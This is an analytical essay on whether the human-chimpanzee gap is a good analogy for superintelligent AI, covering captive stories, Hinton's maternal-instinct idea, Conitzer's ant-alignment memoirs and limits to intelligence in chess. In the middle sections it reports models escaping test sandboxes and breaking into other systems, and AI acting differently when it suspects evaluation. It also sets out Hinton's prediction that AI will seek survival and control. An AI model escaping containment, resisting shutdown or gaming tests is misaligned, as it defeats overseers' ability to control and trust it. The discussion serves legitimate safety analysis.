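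Hinton believes AI can improve a great deal without much more data. In *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Hinton's argument that a language model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and then learn from the contradiction. This should work well in mathematics, where careful checking can show which belief was wrong. If the beliefs are about protons, the contradiction shows that at least one is false, but finding out which may require a new detector tank.

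In *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017), a review of Tegmark's book, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical about learning from little data. Tegmark's fictional AI becomes generally intelligent first and then picks up any particular skill from modest data. Hanson objected that people mostly learn particular skills, and that students often can't apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. An AI like Tegmark's would have to generalise far better than humans do. Later language models support Hanson on one point, since they needed enormous amounts of text. But they also became useful across a far wider range of subjects than any one person can master, which few readers would have expected from his emphasis on particular skills.

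One commenter on Yudkowsky's story objected that the humans only seem to learn so much from so little. They could decode the grids because they had grown up in a rich world and had centuries of mathematics, while a mind that had received only the grids would have had nothing to compare them with. The objection is good when applied to an AI that learns physics from a webcam alone, but weak when applied to one trained on much of what people have written, because that AI also starts with other people's experience.

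### What the stories give the captive

All these stories make the captive more intelligent, but they also provide other advantages that do much of the work.

| Story | The captive's advantage | Reason for wanting to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's kindergartners | An adult's knowledge and body | Could help the children better from outside |
| Barrat's mice | A human mind and body | Hates being a prisoner |
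| Hinton's three-year-olds | Understands the children better than they understand the adult | None given |
| *That Alien Message* | Enormous speed and a whole civilisation | Such powerful and foolish makers seem dangerous |

Only the cell keeps Tegmark's captive in. An adult weighs about four times as much as a five-year-old, so the children could not force the captive back inside once she reached the corridor. If she could speak but not move, she would know just as much, but opening the door would not free her. She would need the children to carry her out and then feed her. She might still get her way, since the children have no other adult to ask, but that would depend on whether they trusted her.

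The captive's education also matters. Without it, the captive would be like the girl raised by chimpanzees and of little use to the children, inside the cell or out of it.

*That Alien Message* gives the humans no physical advantage, since the makers can switch off the computer that runs their universe. In that respect it is the fairest of the four, but it makes a large assumption about people's loyalty. A hundred million of them serve in turn in the crew of nine, and none reveals the plan to the makers in half a billion years. Our species has existed for less than a thousandth of that time. Readers accept this loyalty because they are on the humans' side. The story doesn't address whether a large number of AI systems would be as loyal to one another.

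### Being able to win and wanting to

A captive that could overcome its captors may not want to. Readers of these stories can easily forget this because they imagine the captive with their own motives. Almost any reader would dislike being locked up by mice, but a machine might not mind confinement.

Tegmark's version avoids part of this problem, because his captive doesn't need to hate the cell. The adult wants humanity to flourish, the children are getting in the way, and leaving would help. Nearly any goal could give the captive a similar reason to leave. Hinton makes a similar prediction about AI systems that can act on their own. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects such systems, if they are smart, to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. An AI that wanted only to cure malaria could develop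 both, since it couldn't cure anything once someone had turned it off.

But the prediction doesn't follow from the goal alone. Suppose Tegmark's captive wants the children to flourish and also believes that they have a right to decide who walks around freely. She might stay behind bars, teach them to read and accept that everything will take longer. If winter were coming and they had planted nothing, she would have a harder choice, and whether she left would depend on how much she valued helping them compared with respecting their decision.

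The children may be unable to tell what kind of adult they have. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's version of this problem, in which an eight-year-old has to choose an adult to run a company and some of the candidates are manipulative. The candidates may all be equally able to run the company or rob the child, so testing their ability won't reveal which ones are honest. An interview may not help either, because a dishonest candidate knows what an honest one would say. Hinton has a similar worry about safety tests. ABC Color reports that he calls it the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests.

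*Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of their models had left their test environments and broken into other systems. It adds that Meta soon afterwards reported an agent breaking into another organisation's systems. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel thought the OpenAI and Anthropic models were "amoral" rather than evil, and were only trying to complete their goals. If he is right, these cases resemble Tegmark's captive more than Barrat's, because the models did not need to resent anyone to break out.

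The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects Hinton's description of these systems as beings. Lichtenberg quotes him calling them "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Brock likewise argues that a machine's resistance to interruption doesn't prove that anything inside it fears death. They may both be right about experience, but an AI that breaks into a company's computers causes much the same problem for the company whether or not it experiences anything.

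### Does intelligence bring power?

The stories are written so that the more intelligent side wins. The ordinary comparison depends on the more general claim that much greater intelligence usually brings power over those who have less. Humans and chimpanzees are one example, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for others in its opening post.

The post's author, who is not an expert on animals, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent species in an area controls the rest. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, but leopards still kill some of them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the forest to keep leopards out. If there is no such pattern, human dominance is a single case, and something more specific than greater intelligence must explain it.

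One contributor to the discussion thinks that intelligence becomes much more useful once a species can make better weapons than other animals grow. Another thinks that shelter and stored food came first and led to weapons. A chimpanzee can use a stick, but that does little against a leopard at night, while people with bows can keep leopards away. This is a good defence of the usual comparison, in which AI is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. It also weakens the comparison, because a machine somewhat more intelligent than us might have no more power over us than a chimpanzee has over a leopard, unless its extra intelligence gave it something as useful as the bow.

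The writer David Chapman objects in his book *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, he argues, and both that change and the industrial revolution apparently came from culture rather than better brains.

Chapman is probably right about the industrial revolution, but he seems to underrate early humans. People reached Australia long before anyone farmed, and most of the largest animals there died out after they arrived, although the climate may have contributed. Chimpanzees have never left Africa on their own. Still, human intelligence took a long time to produce much power. Hanson estimates that it took roughly a million years from when our ancestors began to talk, reason and copy one another.

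An AI might not have to wait so long, because people have already accumulated knowledge and written much of it down. It could also think faster. At the speed ratio in *That Alien Message*, a million years of human thought would take less than nine minutes of the makers' time, though physical work such as forging the first axe would not go any faster.

People are also giving AI the means to act. In his February 2026 essay, Smith expected AI to work for increasingly long periods with fewer human decisions, and he expected huge investments in robotics to give it more direct control of the physical world. Early humans had to invent their own tools, but we are building tools for AI and connecting it to them.

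### When the stubborn side wins

Another contributor to the discussion objects to the comparison with chess, in which one side can win only if the other loses. But in most dealings between people or animals, both sides can lose. The contributor's example is the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle contests without a serious fight.

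Suppose two stags want the same patch of grass, which is worth 4 points to either of them, and the loser of a fight loses 10 points. A Hawk always fights. A Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. When two equally strong Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 points or losing 10, for an average of −3.

| A stag's average payoff | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
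| Playing Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Playing Dove | 0 | 2 |

If 40% of the stags are Hawks, both strategies average 1.2 points, so neither drives out the other.

Now suppose one stag can't help fighting and everyone knows it. A clever rival can work out that fighting him averages −3 and walking away gives 0, so she walks away. The stubborn stag gets the grass *because* he can't change his mind. Similarly, a kindergartner who has dropped the only key down a drain can't be talked into opening the cell, however persuasive the adult is.

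This works only while the clever side has no reliable way to win a fight. If she could win 90% of the time, fighting a committed Hawk would gain her 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points on average, so she would fight, and he would lose 8.6 on average. With these payoffs, she gains from fighting whenever her chance of winning is above about 71%. Similarly, a person who has a rifle and wants venison doesn't back away from a determined stag. The clever side can also commit to fighting, and if both sides commit, they get a fight that neither wanted. The children with no key would also be hurt by their commitment if the building caught fire and only the adult knew how to put it out, because they couldn't let the adult out.

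In the game, the weaker side therefore has some hope when the gap between the sides is small, or when it can make a fight harmful to the stronger side whatever that side does. Chimpanzees facing people with rifles would have much less hope.

### Able people who take orders

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Hinton made his remarks in 2025, has often argued that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate. The people in charge of governments and companies are seldom the most intelligent people in them, and many brilliant scientists have no wish to run anything. A company's owner may employ a hundred engineers who all understand the product better than she does.

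This is strong evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to take over, but weaker evidence that the less able can safely employ the far more able. The engineers need their salaries and could go to prison for stealing the company, and the police who would arrest them are about as capable as they are. They also grew up among people and mostly share their employer's idea of decent behaviour. Tegmark's captive faces no police, because everyone else on Earth is five or younger.

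In August 2025 LeCun proposed building AI systems that can act only to achieve set goals within strict limits. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that these limits would include obedience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not running people over. Hinton told the conference that keeping AI submissive would not work, because much smarter systems would find ways round the restrictions. Both men think somebody has to build the right motives in, but LeCun is much more confident about obedience.

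### What "smarter" has to mean

Brock objects that "smarter" is vague, and he also asks how a machine's accomplishments would give it power over people who may oppose it. He imagines a system that is exceptionally good at selling people things they don't need. It might earn a lot of money, but that wouldn't show that it understood what it was doing.

Smith answers that we don't need a single measure of intelligence to see that AI is overtaking us. "Intelligence is as intelligence does," he writes. A submarine doesn't paddle with fins, but it can travel faster than any fish. This is a sensible reply to people who say that AI can't be intelligent because it doesn't think as we do. It doesn't fully answer Brock, since Smith's main examples are mathematics, university courses and software, where nobody is trying to stop the machine. Success in these areas doesn't show how well a system would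 do against people who had noticed what it was doing.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". If this includes goals that other people oppose, a more intelligent machine is more powerful by definition. But then winning a medal for mathematics isn't enough to show that a machine is more intelligent than us in this sense. The difficult question becomes whether a particular machine has this kind of intelligence, rather than whether intelligence leads to power.

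The break-ins of July 2026 are better evidence on this question than mathematics, because the computers' owners didn't want intruders. They show that AI can sometimes get past people's defences, which is a small amount of power in Brock's sense, but not that it could keep that power once people found out.

### A mother governed by her baby

A baby can't speak, walk or feed itself, but when it cries at night, its mother gets up. Hinton calls this "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, according to Rogelberg, and wants AI companies to give their systems something like a mother's instincts.

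In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton explains how he thinks a baby can influence its more capable mother. Evolution made the sound of its crying hard for her to bear, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she really does care about it. He thinks maternal instincts could survive in an AI even if it were able to rewrite its own code, because most mothers would not switch off theirs, knowing that their children would suffer. If one AI "mother" did turn against people, Hinton expects that only other AI mothers could restrain her.

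It probably isn't the only model. The company owner and her engineers are another, though a less extreme one. The parasite *Toxoplasma* has no brain, but it can make infected rodents less afraid of cats, in which it breeds.

"Controlled" is also too strong a word for what the baby does. It can get its mother out of bed, but it can't stop her from taking it to be vaccinated. It gets what it wants mainly when she thinks it's good for the baby or when she is too tired to refuse. People in the baby's position might be safe and well looked after but have little say in anything important. A baby also grows up and makes its own decisions, whereas people might always be less capable than AI.

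The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, objects for a similar reason. Egan's 2025 report quotes her calling it "the wrong way to frame it", because nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Hinton has said that you can fire an assistant but not your mother. A column on TechCentral.ie calls the comparison sexist for treating care as naturally feminine. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but the argument doesn't depend on mothers, since fathers and adoptive parents also get up at night to care for babies.

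The example refutes the claim that a more intelligent mind always does as it likes at the expense of a less intelligent one. The mother could leave the baby but doesn't want to. However, she stays because of instincts and affections that evolution shaped over millions of years, and even so, some parents neglect or abandon their children. If a mother doesn't care about her baby, its crying won't control her, however loud it is. Hinton said in 2025 that it wasn't clear to him how engineers could give an AI that kind of care.

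## Chimpanzees that build humans

In the last of the four role reversals, humans don't exist yet. The chimpanzees decide whether to create them and, before the humans can refuse, can try to make them care about chimpanzees the way Hinton hopes AI will care about people.

### Stories about chimpanzee designers

In one short story, visiting aliens give a group of chimpanzees a drug that makes them brilliant for one generation and a machine that can create any animal they describe. The chimpanzees think of creating humans, who would understand how plants grow and could produce more food than anyone could eat. One chimpanzee, George, is sure humans would share it. Another, Robert, worries that humans might want things chimpanzees have never thought of, or might want the trees. George suggests making humans too weak to climb, since no animal has ever caught a chimpanzee up a tree. To reassure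 Robert, the group also gives humans a fondness for furry creatures with big eyes.

Both precautions work as designed, and humans are poor climbers who like furry animals. But the humans still shoot chimpanzees, cut down their forests and make them ride tricycles in circuses. The humour depends on the reader knowing things the chimpanzees can't. For example, the chimpanzees think their reflections in a pond are a tribe of underwater chimpanzees, so when the first two humans gaze into the water, Robert fears that the tribe is telling them secrets.

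Other stories use the same joke. In *oh think of the bananas*, chimpanzees keep the last man on Earth in a cage, and one of them asks what harm a fast banana peeler could do. Once free, he invents banana farming, waits until they trust him, and escapes. His descendants build things unrelated to bananas, including steam engines and nuclear weapons. The narrator of *natural intelligence is overhyped* dismisses humans as the weakest apes yet, saying they have stunted claws and a good chance of freezing to death.

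These stories are funny because we know how things turned out. Someone could write the same debate about a creation that proved harmless, but few people would. So the stories show how designers could overlook a danger, but they aren't evidence of how often that would happen.

*Concrete Problems in Human Safety*, a mock research paper by two supposed mice, Little and King, is slightly more balanced. They want to make sure that humans keep gathering food out of a desire to leave some for mice, but they admit that humans have already brought mice far more food and warmer nests. Mice happen to like some of the things that people produce for themselves, such as grain stores, though nobody designed humans to provide them.

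### What ants could have asked for

The chimpanzees in the stories give little thought to how to word their instructions. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer focuses on that problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants had somehow managed to align humans with their interests, meaning that humans do what the ants want *by the ants' own concepts*. Humans who cared for ants according to human ideas of ant welfare would not count as aligned.

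Conitzer assumes that the ants' method works and that the humans follow the ants' instructions. He leaves aside whether the arrangement is fair to the humans. He then writes seven short memoirs from the perspective of humans living under different instructions.

| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks that ants recognise | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but never study disease, and colonies die out |
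| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to spear them |
| The same old tasks, with free time for science | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
| Tell them things | They can point out food, but cannot explain infection |
| Act on science, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse |
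| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who must stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council argues over theories of what ants want, and sends some of them travelling at nearly the speed of light |

The antifungal drug shows the difficulty most clearly. If the ants list the actions they will allow, such as carrying and building, the drug won't be on the list. If they allow anything that earns the humans a reward, they allow both the drug and the anteater farm. They can't make an exception for farms, because they have no concept of a farm.

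The colonies die even though the humans who identify the fungus do as the ants asked. The anteater farms come from reading instructions too literally, but Conitzer says they differ from the usual examples about AI. People can see why an AI that wants only paperclips might turn everything into paperclips, and would blame themselves for not expecting it, whereas the ants could not understand the farm even after humans built it around them. In Yudkowsky's terms, humans are strongly uncontainable for ants.

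The ants might do better to give the humans a goal and let them choose the method. "Keep as many ants alive as possible" would permit the drug. It would also permit a warehouse in which trillions of ants live in drawers and eat sugar water, and the ants could not rule that out, just as they could not rule out the farm.

The last memoir replaces fixed goals with whatever the ants would want if they understood. Conitzer doubts that there is always an answer to what they would want, since an ant that understood space travel would be a very different ant. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be a human conclusion about what is good for ants.

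Such a conclusion might be acceptable if moral realism is true, that is, if there are facts about right and wrong for a more capable mind to discover. But people might not like those facts. Conitzer imagines that the right thing turns out to be letting humanity die out gradually and filling the universe with a society of lizards. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy.

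Some of the seven outcomes are much worse than others. The fungus would presumably have killed the colonies even if humans had never existed, so ants who go without the drug are no worse off than they would have been without humans. The anteater farms harm the ants. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for one of the milder outcomes, provided they admit what they are giving up. That seems a reasonable choice for a cautious designer, who may prefer an AI that leaves some diseases uncured to one that might do the equivalent of farming anteaters.

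### Chimpanzees and people in place of ants

Ants make Conitzer's case easier, because it is unclear whether an ant wants anything. Chimpanzees do want things, and people can often tell what they want. If a chimpanzee asked for protection from leopards, it would mean much the same thing as a person would.

The problem with methods remains. Vets in central Africa treat wild mountain gorillas for infections, sometimes by shooting them with antibiotic darts. The gorilla presumably sees this as an attack. If gorillas had written the rules for vets, they would surely have banned darts, and some gorillas would have died of untreated infections.

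Contraception raises the council's problem too. Many sanctuaries lack room for more infants, so they give it to their chimpanzees. It is hard to say what a chimpanzee would choose if she understood contraception, overcrowding and the sanctuary's budget.

Unlike ants and chimpanzees, people can give instructions that cover things they haven't thought of. If a woman left money in 1900 for her great-grandchildren's education, her bequest would cover a degree in computer science, even though she could not have imagined one. Vinding argues that one mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish cannot think abstractly. If he is right, people are in a far better position than ants to instruct a more capable mind.

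Even abstract words can be hard to apply when something new becomes possible. In 1939 the US Congress extended social security benefits to the children of workers who had died. In 2012 the Supreme Court had to decide whether this covered twins who were conceived with their father's frozen sperm and born eighteen months after he died. It ruled that the answer depended on state inheritance law. Nobody knows whether Congress in 1939 would have agreed, but everyone in the case understood how the twins were conceived, so they could argue about what "child" should mean.

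Conitzer considers whether people might be in a similar position with a superintelligence. Perhaps it would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to decisions, with a lot of help. He doubts this because it assumes that people could eventually learn everything important. As evidence, he points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

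The example is rather weak, because physicists who lack that intuition can still calculate what a laser will do, and a government that understands even less can decide who may use one. People mainly need to know a plan's consequences to accept or refuse it.

Unlike an ant, a person can tell an AI to explain its plan and wait for an answer. But this helps only if the explanation is honest and short enough to follow. The AI would probably have to provide the explanation itself, so for people, Conitzer's problem partly becomes the question of whether the AI wants to cooperate, which he set aside.

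Conitzer thinks it is more realistic to expect an AI that is far better than people at some things and worse at others. For example, it might suddenly release an organism that kills everyone, even though it couldn't develop a truly new scientific theory. People might understand such a plan perfectly well, but too late to stop it.

### Chimpanzees did not steer evolution

Carlsmith discusses the argument that we should be careful about building more intelligent agents, just as chimpanzees should be careful about building humans if they had the choice. One of his doubts is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled what happens to mice. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while people will control many parts of the process that produces AI. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that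 lived several million years ago, so chimpanzees were not even our ancestors.

A comment on the forum post *Are We Their Chimps?* makes the same objection. Another comment suggests that today's language models are the chimpanzees from which superintelligence will develop, and that we are its gods. It adds that people have not been very good at doing what their gods want. The post itself instead predicts that a superintelligence will identify with humans as its forerunners and protect them. It mentions Jane Goodall, who spent much of her life campaigning for chimpanzees, but most people, including most highly intelligent ones, have not done this.

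Carlsmith's objection doesn't remove his own worry either. He leaves open whether people's control over the process will be enough to get the results they want. He also argues that a mistake could be unusually hard to correct. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread, whereas an AI with the wrong objectives might work against the people who want to correct it.

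### What a designer can do

Developers choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour they reward, but they don't write its motives directly. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, and predicts that AI will end up with messy drives that differ from the intended ones.

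Natural selection, however, had no intentions and could not stop to examine an animal, so dog breeders may be a better comparison. They turned wolves into animals that mostly like people, which is encouraging, but breeding for flat faces also produced pugs that struggle to breathe. The comparison is limited because no breeder has had to manage a dog more intelligent than the breeder.

Developers can also test an AI before they release it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed its models in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) that had been deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

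That is a large improvement, unless the newer model behaved well because it suspected a test. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates more broadly that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

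A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting any differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that suspicion had influenced a decision in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real work.

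Developers can also look inside an AI, which no chimpanzee could do with a human. A neural network contains many simple units called neurons, and researchers had long thought that most of them mixed unrelated ideas. For instance, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. He thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects pointy things, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

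Research at Anthropic supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to help an auditor find behaviour hidden in a model. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it. A developer relying on ordinary tests might have missed this.

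Understanding most neurons individually is still far from understanding a plan. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Such combinations may be harder to follow in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word or piece of a word as the smallest.

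Inspection may also face the ants' problem. Researchers describe neurons in terms of concepts they already have, such as pointiness. If a neuron stood for an idea no one had ever had, researchers could see when it fired but might not know what to call it.

People can also choose not to build a superintelligence. This may be their most valuable advantage, since it doesn't require them to understand the AI. But it works only if everyone who could build one makes the same choice. In *oh think of the bananas*, the chimpanzees are still discussing whether to free the man when one of them, RunFaster, runs over and opens the cage. He asks the man to remember this when it is time to share the bananas.

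George becomes cautious only in old age, after two humans threaten him with weapons. He realises that humans might find the aliens' machine and use it to create something that even they could not understand, so he smashes it with a rock.

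## Can a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees occur again?

George's worry is that the step from chimpanzees to humans could happen again, with humans on the lower side. Many people who make the ordinary comparison reason in a similar way. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a ranking of minds by intelligence, and humans come well above chimpanzees in it.
2. Humans are far from the top.
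3. A large step up from humans would be the same kind of step as the one from chimpanzees to humans.
4. Therefore an AI far enough above humans could do things that humans could not understand.

The argument assumes that people can build an AI as far above them as they are above chimpanzees. Its conclusion is about understanding, not power, so it could be true even of an AI that never harmed anyone.

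### Where Einstein belongs on the scale

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes two diagrams of intelligence. The first, the scale people use in everyday life, runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky prefers a longer line, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end. The last two are very close together, and the line continues far to the right.

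He puts Einstein and the village idiot close together because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement and their genes differ only in minor ways. He writes that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

They may have had different things in mind. Yudkowsky meant the distance between brain designs, and a small difference in design can have a large effect. If two cars are identical except that one has a broken fuel pump, their designs are almost the same, but that car doesn't move.

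Vinding criticises one numerical scale of intelligence, and the blogger Scott Alexander made up another in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) to explain what a gradual rise of AI would look like.

| Invented scores | Rat | Chimpanzee | Village idiot | Average person | Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale that Vinding criticises | 30 | 60 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| *Superintelligence FAQ* | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 200 |

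On both scales, the village idiot is 30 points above the chimpanzee. But Einstein is 10 points above the village idiot on the first scale and 140 points above him on the second. Which gap is larger therefore depends on the scale, and neither scale is based on measurements.

Real measurements don't settle the matter either. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander discusses the encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2).

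Alexander had found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing until he saw data that the researcher Katja Grace had collected on computer games. If the village idiot and Einstein were as close in intelligence as the diagram shows, a program that matched the village idiot should soon overtake Einstein. But chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

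Under one of Alexander's explanations, both sides could be right. He imagines a girl with a fast gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. Brains that evolved for other purposes may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and a good player may have found a more efficient method. Two nearly identical brains could therefore differ greatly in chess ability.

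Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like the village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but he puts it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He hasn't changed his mind about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's.

### How much room is left in chess

Vinding uses chess to question that room as well. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how many points one player will score against another on average, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A player whose rating is D points lower than the opponent's has an expected score of

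1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

In the Elo rating system, every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A 700-point difference gives odds of about 56 to 1 (10^(700/400)), so the weaker player can expect about 1/57 of the total score, or 1.7%. Over a hundred games, that might be three or four draws and no wins.

Vinding puts a beginner's chess rating at about 300 and an "Expert" rating between 2,000 and 2,199. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible chess machine would be rated about 3,600, and concludes that Carlsen is much closer to perfection than to a beginner.

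| Weaker player | Stronger player | Difference | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) | Carlsen (2,882) | 2,582 | 0.00004% |
| Expert (2,100) | Carlsen (2,882) | 782 | 1.1% |
| Carlsen (2,882) | Perfect machine (3,600) | 718 | 1.6% |

This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's diagram, but it depends on the figure of 3,600. That figure probably goes back to *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012), which rated players by the quality of their moves, as judged by the chess program Rybka 3. Players with lower average error had higher ratings, and extending this trend to zero error gave a rating of 3,571. But a player with zero error on this measure is one who always chooses a move that Rybka 3 rates as best. Rybka 3 came out in 2008, and later programs would find mistakes in its choices.

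Regan gave a second reason. If a player rated 2,800 can draw one game in fifty against some opponent, that player scores 1% of the points. The formula then puts the opponent about 798 points higher, at just under 3,600. This works only if top players could draw that often against a perfect machine. A contributor to the forum discussion *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) expected one existing program to beat any human in every ordinary game, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. Nobody has played those games, but one draw in 5,000 would mean a gap of about 1,600 points, which would put the program near 4,500 on Carlsen's scale.

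The strongest programs have already passed 3,600 on some lists. Stockfish had a rating of about 3,650 in standard chess in November 2026, according to CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess programs. That doesn't refute Vinding, because programs earn these ratings mainly against one another, while Carlsen earned his against people. Ratings also change with the starting position. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,093 points in a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and at 3,829 in another shuffled version.

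Draws also shrink rating gaps. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder reports a test in which a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other strong programs. It won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 points. Without the draws, its score would be 87%, which corresponds to a lead of about 327 points.

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) suggests that no player will ever reach an Elo rating far above 4,000. He thinks chess is essentially a draw, so a sufficiently strong player can avoid losing to any opponent. If so, the ceiling is due to chess rather than to a limit on minds. Noughts and crosses is the extreme case, since people can already play it perfectly.

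Games with a handicap are also evidence of the gap. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, has played fast games against versions of the program Leela that start with a piece missing. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela was missing a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it was missing a rook. A missing rook is a handicap of about four pawns, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Fast games favor the machine, and Nakamura might do better with more time to think. Still, a program that can beat one of the best humans while missing a rook is further ahead than Carlsen's expected score of 1.6% suggests.

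Chess also leaves out the kind of surprise that matters most for the argument. Both players know every legal move, so neither can surprise the other the way an air conditioner would surprise someone from 1517. A stronger player can find better moves but cannot add a piece, bribe the referee or discover an unknown rule.

Outside chess, people are far from the top at many mental tasks. Yudkowsky points out that multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration. Brains also have biological limits that computers don't. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably close to the *least* intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that we hold this position because we got there first. This makes the second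 premise plausible for many tasks, but the room for improvement must vary greatly between them.

### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers reject the ranking altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. A mind can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others. Any single score has to weight these goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no set of weights is the right one.

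The choice of weights can change whether a machine or a person scores higher overall. Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at running an office, while a person scores 50 at both. If the two tasks count equally, the machine averages 55 and the person 50. If running an office counts three times as much as mathematics, the machine's average falls to 37.5 and the person's stays at 50.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange". They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI may never pass through a stage of roughly human ability in all areas. It may be far better than people at some things while still worse at others. They therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from a single test. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI can do everything a person with that score could do. A silly mistake doesn't show that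 an AI is stupid, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that humans lack general intelligence.

Self-driving cars fitted this description in 2017, according to the Slate Star Codex essay. Alexander thought they already reacted faster than people and were less likely to get lost, but coped worse with ice or with animals running into the road. Such a car may look like an ordinary driver on average, even though no ordinary driver has the same strengths and weaknesses.

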